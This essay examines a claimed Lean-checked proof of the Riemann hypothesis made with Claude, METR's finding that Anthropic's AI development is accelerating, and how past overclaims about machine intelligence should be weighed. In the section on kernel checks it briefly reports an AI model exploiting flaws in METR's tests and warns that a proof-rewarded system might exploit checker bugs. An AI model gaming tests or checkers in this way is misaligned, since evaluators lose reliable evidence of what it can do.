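On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, as The Next Web reported. If, for example, 300 of the manuscripts had no formal proof and each of those was 95 per cent likely to be right, about 15 would be wrong, and nobody would know which until specialists had read them. The number of manuscripts therefore shows how much the model wrote, but gives little indication of how many new theorems mathematicians have accepted.

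At least one of OpenAI's announcements that day influenced other work. Alpöge's timeline of his project begins with that announcement and ends six weeks later with the Riemann hypothesis.

### What Alpöge released

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to almost all complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of those other points have real part ½. Their position determines how evenly the primes are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and if Riemann was right, a standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

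Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of code in Lean, a proof-checking language, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive also contains a proof of the same statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. News reports mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it is best not to rely on it.

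The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about curves in finite number systems. Stepanov wanted to show that a curve can't have too many points. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at each point several times over, in the way that *x*³ is zero three times over at 0. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros counted like this. If each of *N* points counts *m* times, then

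*N* ≤ *D*/*m*

so a polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero ten times over at each point allows at most 100 points.

Repeated zeros involve calculus, and nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers. The new proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the range of primes under study, so primes up to a million need roughly a thousand lifts.

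### How Lean checks a proof

A *formal proof* is a proof written so that a computer program can check every step. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Suppose a theorem says that every number divisible by 4 is even. To apply it to 12, the writer must also supply a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, and the kernel checks that this is what the theorem requires. The person or AI system writing the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel checks all of their work.

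Nobody therefore had to read 17 million lines to find out whether the steps were valid. Alessandro Maria Masullo is working on a separate attempt at the hypothesis, a 940-page manuscript that he says is far from ready. If he finishes it as ordinary prose, specialists will have to read it to check it.

An accepted proof can still mislead people, for example if the theorem it proves is not the famous one. An author could quietly redefine the zeta function so that the hypothesis became trivial. Alpöge's main theorem uses the definition already in Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics. It covers every complex number at which zeta is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, and requires each to have real part ½. (It also excludes the number 1, where zeta has no value.) Volunteers read the definitions by hand and confirmed that his copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the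 official one. Two separate tools confirmed that he had proved the theorems he was supposed to prove.

Volunteers also used the proof to derive Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For every whole number *n* above 5,040, it puts a ceiling on the sum of the numbers that divide *n*:

sum of divisors of *n* < 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*)

The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, which is below the ceiling of about 39,877. A mistaken version of the hypothesis would probably not lead to such a concrete statement about ordinary arithmetic.

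An author could also hide an assumption in a proof. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or declare a new axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. An author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and "prove" it in one line. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. Searches of the source files also found no "sorry".

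The kernel itself might have a bug. This is a more serious worry with AI proofs, because a system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may find a flaw that an honest mathematician would never stumble on. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws of another kind in METR's tests. To guard against a kernel bug, the volunteers ran other kernels that different people had written independently. Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. The designers of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have formal proofs that these programs can't accept a false proof. Mint (2026) explains that the checkers worked from an export with no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with them.

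These checks are less independent than their number suggests, because all the kernels apply the same logical rules. If those rules contained a contradiction, all the kernels might fail to detect it. This is unlikely, though, and mathematicians have accepted many theorems on the judgment of a few referees, who are much more likely to miss a mistake.

By 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in the proof, but Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was still waiting for a run of Comparator, the official tool for comparing a proof with the intended statement. Comparator's kernel checks of the original archive had not finished on 22 November.

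### Shorter proofs and the prize

A shorter proof soon made that delay unimportant. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and a more readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had already checked all the original files, ran Comparator on the compact version. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels had accepted it after five hours. He had to run it without the usual protective sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with one. The short version proves exactly the same theorems, so it would be enough even if the original had a fault everyone had missed.

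People are making slower progress towards a proof they can read. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from known theorems. But the guide doesn't prove the main inequality, which in the version of 22 November depends on thirteen further statements, none of which it proves in full. Lean has checked the whole argument, but Rubinstein's readers still have to rely on that check for the hardest part.

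The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said that the rules come from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to the same outlet's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. An archive of code on a personal website doesn't obviously meet the publication rule. The institute's delay is therefore not evidence that the proof is wrong.

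### What a proof is worth if nobody understands it

De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be something people can share and understand. Mathematicians prize proofs, they argue, because you can in principle go through a proof yourself and have reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone. For most of history, proving a theorem also meant grasping the ideas that make it true, which other mathematicians could then use. On this view, a formal proof that no one understands may be certain and still not do what mathematicians want from proofs.

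Nobody yet fully understands the proof, according to James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for his work on prime numbers. He was delighted by the news but found it "slightly unsatisfying" to get the proof from an AI system. The number theorist Hector Pasten hoped that a correct proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, but only if people understood it.

The point about trust is weaker. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Lean checks, and Rubinstein has published the scripts. This requires some trust in the software, but much less trust in other people than accepting a long proof in an unfamiliar field. The phrase "empty triumph" in the article's title also goes too far, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis and no longer need to. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang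 Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check more cases than a person could. Many disliked the proof, but the theorem is now standard.

### Alpöge's share and Claude's

Alpöge's note gives more detail about the division of labour than the phrase "working with Claude" does. He writes that he already had a simpler "toy" problem that combined two very different ideas, and that he guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in parts of the argument and that his summary of them might make no sense.

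The published accounts disagree about who had the central idea. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain of transformations and Claude with working out its length. Maier reads Alpöge as crediting Claude with the chain as well. In the long extracts reprinted by the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge writes that the toy problem "led us" to examine such chains and that Claude suggested the length. Two people who had worked closely for six weeks might find it just as hard to say whose idea it was.

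As with the enzyme, a dated record of the conversations would help establish Claude's share of the work. It would also help to give the same version of Claude what was known on 6 October and see how far it gets without Alpöge. Only Anthropic can arrange that test, since Alpöge used an internal version of the model. For now, the evidence for Claude's share comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who made his announcement a day after the company's stock-market debut. He calls the cynical interpretation of the timing false, and his account may well be accurate, but the many people who checked the proof did not verify who thought of it.

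### From a theorem to superintelligence

Musk's announcement that superintelligence had arrived depends on more than the proof. Someone who draws that conclusion from it needs all of these premises:

1. The proof is correct and proves the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Claude did the part of the work that had defeated everyone else.
3. Claude can do such things repeatedly, on problems that nobody picked to suit it.
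4. A system this good at mathematics is similarly good in nearly every other cognitive domain.
5. In those domains it greatly exceeds the best people.

Lean settles whether the proof is correct, and Alpöge's account is fairly good evidence of Claude's part in it. It is harder to know how often Claude can do this. AI systems had solved other famous problems earlier in the year, but outsiders don't know how many problems people at Anthropic had tried without success.

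Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, makes the best case that the Riemann hypothesis was not a lucky pick. He writes that one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other mathematical problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have chosen it just because a machine had solved it. Experts did not think it was easy, either. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said 35 days earlier that it needed something beyond current AI.

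However, even a problem named in advance may not be a good test of general intelligence. People also named chess in advance, and Deep Blue passed that test without general intelligence. Claude is far more general, so its proof is better evidence about its other abilities, but how much better depends on what those abilities have in common with proving theorems.

Yudkowsky answers that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. That is plausible for work that a program can check as reliably as Lean checks proofs, but much less plausible for deciding which question is worth asking or judging what a client wants. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that superintelligence has arrived. He compares the proof to uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that could go further.

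### METR inside Anthropic

METR had already tried to measure whether AI was improving AI. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, and on 5 November they reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor.)

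The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement also draws on other evidence and is less precise. METR compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

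Part of this finding depends on three unreleased models, so outsiders can't reproduce it. With only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, and didn't speed up lastingly. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that covers AI risk, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to bring a one-off gain. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the remaining 14 are only 1.4 times the old rate, the figure Ord reaches.

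The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index is not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be true, but outsiders still have only the index to examine. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did test the finding against public data. He had expected to cast doubt on it, but the test convinced him that it was right.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though METR says this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

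Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and its earlier trial with programmers shows why. But even an accurate 12 would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

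1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

which equals 2 when *f* is about 55 per cent. The rest might be waiting for experiments to finish, or deciding which ones to run.

The index also covers only tasks that are easy to mark, so progress on messier work may have been slower. But it can understate progress too. METR points out that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve some of the field's hardest problems.

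### Trusting an evaluator

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason has some force, since anyone who fears rapid progress should hesitate to publish details that could speed it up. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take METR's word for more than METR thinks ideal.

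There are good reasons to believe that METR reported what it really thought. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it said that the company's public report from August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since stated in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models. The filing gives METR some support, but Anthropic was judging from much the same data.

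It is unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic better. Investors might like to hear that Claude speeds up the company's research, but a critic could ask why its chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time.

Honesty is not enough, however, when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's own staff disagreed about the evidence, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, and their view of possible bottlenecks changed several times. Researchers usually deal with ambiguous data by letting others look for a different explanation, as Ord did with the index, but nobody outside the two organisations can do that for the redacted part. Sceptics of the Riemann proof, by contrast, can download the files and run a different checker, so they hardly need to trust Alpöge, Sutherland or Rubinstein.

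Anthropic could reduce this dependence without publishing its methods. It could give a second group the same access and have that group reach its own estimate before seeing METR's. It could also give its forecasts for future models to someone outside the company, who would publish them once the models came out. If Anthropic releases the three internal models, outsiders can run them on public benchmarks and see whether the scores confirm the faster pace, but they still won't be able to tell how much of the acceleration came from Claude.

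## How much past errors should count

People who can't examine the evidence for a claim, such as the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted, often judge it by what happened to similar claims before. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, dismisses the idea that AI models will soon build far better models as a "warmed-over version" of one that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has other reasons for doubt, including his view that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. But many people rely on the history alone:

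1. Earlier claims that machines had matched or passed human intelligence, or soon would, were mostly false or premature.
2. The new claim is another of the same kind.
3. So the new claim is probably false.

Past errors can be a good reason to doubt a new claim. People can doubt the latest perpetual-motion machine without taking it apart, because the earlier ones failed. For machine intelligence, how much past errors should count depends on what the earlier claims were and how closely the new one resembles them.

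### Twenty-one claims

| Date | Episode | Narrow result | Broad inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | Mechanical Turk | A machine plays chess: false | Machines can think: unsupported |
| 1904 | Clever Hans | A horse does sums: false | An animal reasons like a person: unsupported |
| 1957 | Logic Theorist | It proves theorems: true | Machines will soon do any human work: false |
| 1958 | Perceptron | It learns to sort cards: true | It will soon talk and be conscious: false |
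| 1966 | ELIZA | It keeps a conversation going: true | It understands people: false |
| 1979 | MYCIN | It prescribes about as well as specialists for meningitis: supported | It is ready for hospitals: false |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | It beats the chess champion: true | Such chess takes general intelligence: false |
| 2011 | Watson | It wins a quiz show: true | It can advise on cancer: not borne out |
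| 2014 | Eugene Goostman | It fools a third of the judges: true | It thinks: unsupported |
| 2015 | ImageNet programs | They label photographs better than people: false for well-trained people | Machines see better than people: false |
| 2016 | Hinton on radiology | Software reads some scans well: true | Radiologists will soon be unnecessary: false |
| 2018 | SQuAD | Programs match crowd workers' answers: true | Machines read better than people: unsupported |
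| 2018 | Microsoft's translator | It equals professionals on news: did not hold up | Machines translate as well as people: false |
| 2022 | LaMDA | It talks as if it had feelings: true | It has feelings: unsupported |
| 2022 | KataGo | It outplays the best professionals: true | No person can beat it: false |
| 2023 | GPT-4's bar exam | It passes: true | It outdoes nine in ten lawyers: false |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5's Turing test | People take it for human in short chats: true | It has human intelligence: unsupported |
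| 2025 | GPT-5 and Erdős | It solves ten open problems: false | It does original mathematics: unsupported at the time |
| May 2026 | Google's agents | They build an operating system from one prompt: unverified | They can build large software unaided: unverified |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | It beats typical testers at puzzle games: true with one harness | AGI has arrived: not shown |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude proved it: true | Superintelligence has arrived: not shown |

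The narrow result held up in 15 of the 21 cases, provided the claim is stated with its conditions. The evidence did not support the broad inference in any of the 21. The first premise therefore holds for claims of general intelligence but not for claims that a machine did a particular thing. Someone who disbelieved every claim would have been wrong about Deep Blue, Watson and the Riemann hypothesis.

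These episodes are a biased sample, though. People retell stories that ended in embarrassment or made history, and forget forecasts that were dull and roughly right. Few people remember, for example, the engineers who expected machines to sort the post by reading addresses.

Collections of forecasts have a similar problem. Muehlhauser looked at 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Only three individual forecasts dated from between 1971 and 1992, so the collection is poor support for the joke that experts have always promised thinking machines in twenty years. Muehlhauser adds that early researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason than the optimists to write about dates.

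Even if every past announcement of generally superhuman machines was false, that record is less informative than it seems. Any announcement made before such machines exist is false, whether they arrive next year or never. The record so far would look the same in either case, so it mainly shows how readily people make such announcements.

Still, a long run of failures is some reason to expect another. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that puts the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes at 1/(*n* + 2). After 18 false claims of general intelligence, for instance, the next would have a 5 per cent chance of being true. But the rule treats every claim as equally likely to be true before anyone looks at the evidence, an assumption that depends on the second premise.

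### Which earlier claims to count

A *reference class* is the set of earlier cases that someone compares a new one with. Alpöge's proof shows how much the choice of class can matter. Mathematicians had been announcing proofs of the Riemann hypothesis since at least 1885, when Thomas Stieltjes said he had one. Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians of his time, presented another in 2018. None of these proofs held up, so on 20 November 2026 a sceptic had a strong inductive argument against Alpöge, but its conclusion was wrong. His proof also belonged to the class of proofs that Lean accepts and whose final statement outsiders have confirmed, and those are hardly ever wrong.

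No rule determines which earlier claims to compare a new one with, but those that rested on the same kind of evidence are usually a better guide than those with similar wording. Newport compares today's talk of self-improving AI with I. J. Good's in the 1960s, and the wording is close. Good's dates for an intelligence explosion were wrong, but his reasoning wasn't tested, because nobody had built the machine he was reasoning about. METR examined a company that already uses AI to build AI. A doubled pace on well-specified tasks is far from an explosion, but it is evidence that nobody had in the 1960s, and the age of the idea doesn't help in weighing it.

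### Forecasts that were too cautious

The inductive argument also works against sceptics, who have been wrong too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 exercise in which 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) estimated the chances of various events. Several questions were about AI, including three on the scores language models would achieve in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

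| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3 per cent chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, but four such surprises are harder to excuse. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000, and the specialists' at about 1 in 500. The outcomes weren't independent, because the same progress in language models raised all the scores. The forecasters' error was therefore less extreme than these figures suggest, though it was still in one direction.

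The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. So a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain their caution about AI. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risks, including those from AI, so the results don't show whom to believe about the distant future.

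Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a more recent case, though it is easy to overstate. In January, her median forecast for the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a low estimate of 15 and a high of 40. Only weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That was still below her median, but ten months remained, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She gave less weight to the 12-hour estimate, which was uncertain, than to the model's results on the underlying tasks. It had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person over eight hours at least once. METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons as long as those she forecast, so they couldn't confirm either forecast.

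Forecasters have also recently erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, to rise from 72 per cent to nearly 90 during 2025, but it ended the year at about 80. The faulty tasks that OpenAI later found may explain some of the shortfall.

The announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected a solution in 2035 a week before the announcement.

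The best-known failed denial is probably Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", from March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the gold-medal results two years after that. Marcus says he never denied that models would improve, and meant that more data and computing power would not remove particular weaknesses, such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning. On that reading he was partly right, because models still make things up and developers have added other methods, such as letting a model run code. But few people who read the title in 2022 would have expected an Olympiad gold by 2025. A forecast that its author can defend after either outcome has the same fault as Huang's announcement of AGI, which named no task.

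### The AI effect and moving goalposts

Sceptics can also avoid admitting a mistake by no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the *AI effect*. People once considered reading printed text, recognising speech and playing chess central problems of AI, but many now regard the programs that do these things as ordinary software. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the quip that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The AI effect also distorts the historical record by removing successes from the list of AI's achievements.

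Dropping a test after a machine passes it is sometimes justified, because people may learn that a machine can pass it without having the ability they cared about. Readers can distinguish this from evasion by checking whether the critic had stated the criterion beforehand.

After Deep Blue, Hofstadter stopped treating chess skill as a sign of general intelligence. He wasn't changing his standard, because he had already said what he meant by general intelligence, and a program that could only play chess plainly didn't have it.

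LeCun can make a similar defence. In a 2022 paper on machine intelligence, he had already asked how an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours. Some people took his reply to Musk as a new excuse, but he didn't invent the criterion after hearing about the proof. He may still be wrong that it matters.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and argues that AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. That is also an old criterion, since OpenAI's definition of AGI, which it published in 2018, requires a highly autonomous system. But he adds that a proof of 250,000 pages is hardly elegant. If someone used that to deny that Claude had shown mathematical ability, it would be a new requirement, since people had asked for years whether a machine could prove the hypothesis, with no condition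 about elegance. (The page count itself is doubtful.)

People who announce breakthroughs also change their tests, usually to make them easier. Musk, for instance, has used two definitions of AGI, one much easier to meet than the other. In October 2026 Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said superintelligent AI could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Unless he specifies now which people the AI would have to outperform, and at which tasks, nobody will be able to tell in 2028 whether he was right.

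The rule shouldn't stop people from learning. A critic may not realize that an ability matters until they see a machine without it. The new criterion may still be sound, but the critic should write it down before the next machine takes the test and accept the result.

### A worked example

The record of earlier claims provides a starting estimate, which new evidence should then change. Bayes' rule describes by how much:

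odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, based on past claims, a new claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. A company then announces that the claim is true, and companies are three times as likely to announce this when it is true as when it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 19, and the chance to 3/22, or about 14 per cent.

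If the evidence is instead a successful test by an independent team, and that result is thirty times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds become 30 to 19, and the chance that the claim is true becomes 30/49, or 61 per cent. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 such claims are true. If 90 per cent of the true claims and 3 per cent of the false ones pass the test, then 45 true claims and about 29 false ones pass.

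| Starting estimate | After an announcement | After an independent replication instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% |
| 20% | 43% | 88% |

Someone who starts with an estimate of 1 per cent can reasonably go on doubting after one replication, which raises her estimate to 23 per cent. A second, equally strong replication would raise it to 90 per cent, as long as the second team couldn't have made the same mistake as the first. Past errors would then no longer be a good reason for her to keep doubting.

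The Lean checks leave almost no doubt that the Riemann proof is correct, but the proof is weak evidence for broader claims about AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta takes it to show that AI has exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. A system that was brilliant only at problems with checkable answers could also have produced the proof. If such a proof is, say, twice as likely when Wang's claim is true as when it is false, it raises a 5 per cent estimate of the claim's probability to about 10 per cent, however many checkers accept the proof.

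### Money and reputations

Anthropic's shares began trading the day before Alpöge's announcement. The company raised more than $107 billion, and its seven founders sold over 23 million of their own shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion in total at that price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The commentator Liv Boeree joked that the location of a function's zeros now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Musk announced the singularity in a reply to her.

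The timing of the announcement is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct, mainly because the result of Lean's check doesn't depend on who owns the shares. The company had also already sold its shares by then, so the proof couldn't have raised the sale price, though it could have raised the value of what the founders kept.

Doubters have interests too. LeCun has founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising them. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it had a reason to object when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from them. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models kept improving, and anyone can check this. If it is right,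 the comparison was with superforecasters as they were in 2024, and Good Judgment's interest in the result doesn't change that.

Doubt can also attract an audience even when no money is involved. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a woman who describes herself as a physics graduate student claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that accounts with large followings shared her claim, and that she repeated it after the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared their confidence. He thinks there was demand for her scepticism, which may explain why the claim spread, but the reason to reject it is that the checkers accepted the proof.

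Under Bayes' rule, a person's motive to announce a breakthrough makes the announcement less informative, but it is a poor reason to believe the opposite. If the person would make the announcement whether or not the breakthrough had happened, the announcement is no evidence either way and can be ignored. Someone who thought the breakthrough 5 per cent likely should still think so. The estimate should fall only if the person is more likely to make the announcement when it is false.

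Knowing a claimant's motive can also help readers look for conditions missing from a claim. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had fully exploited a test version of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, in 72 per cent of attempts. Nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those bugs, the rate was 4.4 per cent. Anthropic reported the lower rate itself, so readers who dismissed everything the company published would have missed it, while those who trusted the company might have repeated only the higher one.

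### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams tries to keep what is sound in the inductive argument. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) considers the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, which will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that these systems will then transform the world very fast. Williams leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism" about this view.

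A responsible sceptic, in Williams's sense, doubts the predicted speed and scale of change but accepts what current systems can do. Such a sceptic doesn't dismiss them as fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human thought has some mysterious ingredient that no machine could reproduce. One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that crazy things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs very strong evidence. This uses the inductive argument as a starting estimate, which evidence can change.

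He also says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is conclusive, so a sceptic has to allow that the people forecasting superintelligence might be right. He adds that the best of those arguments show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than the forecasters expect, and that the forecasters could still be right about its direction.

A forecast that gets the direction right but the date wrong is sometimes of little use. Simon was right about the direction of computer chess, and Hinton still claims he was right about the direction of radiology, but anyone who had planned around their dates would have gone badly wrong. Williams's point about direction is more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence at all than to a student choosing a career, who needs to know roughly when it will arrive.

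His other point, that the sceptic might be wrong, matters most when waiting is dangerous. A 14 per cent chance that superintelligence has arrived is too low for a newspaper to report it as fact, but a city would build a barrier against a flood that was much less likely. The Clay Institute loses little by waiting two years before it accepts a proof, but if a regulator waited that long to accept that a system was dangerous, the harm might already have happened.
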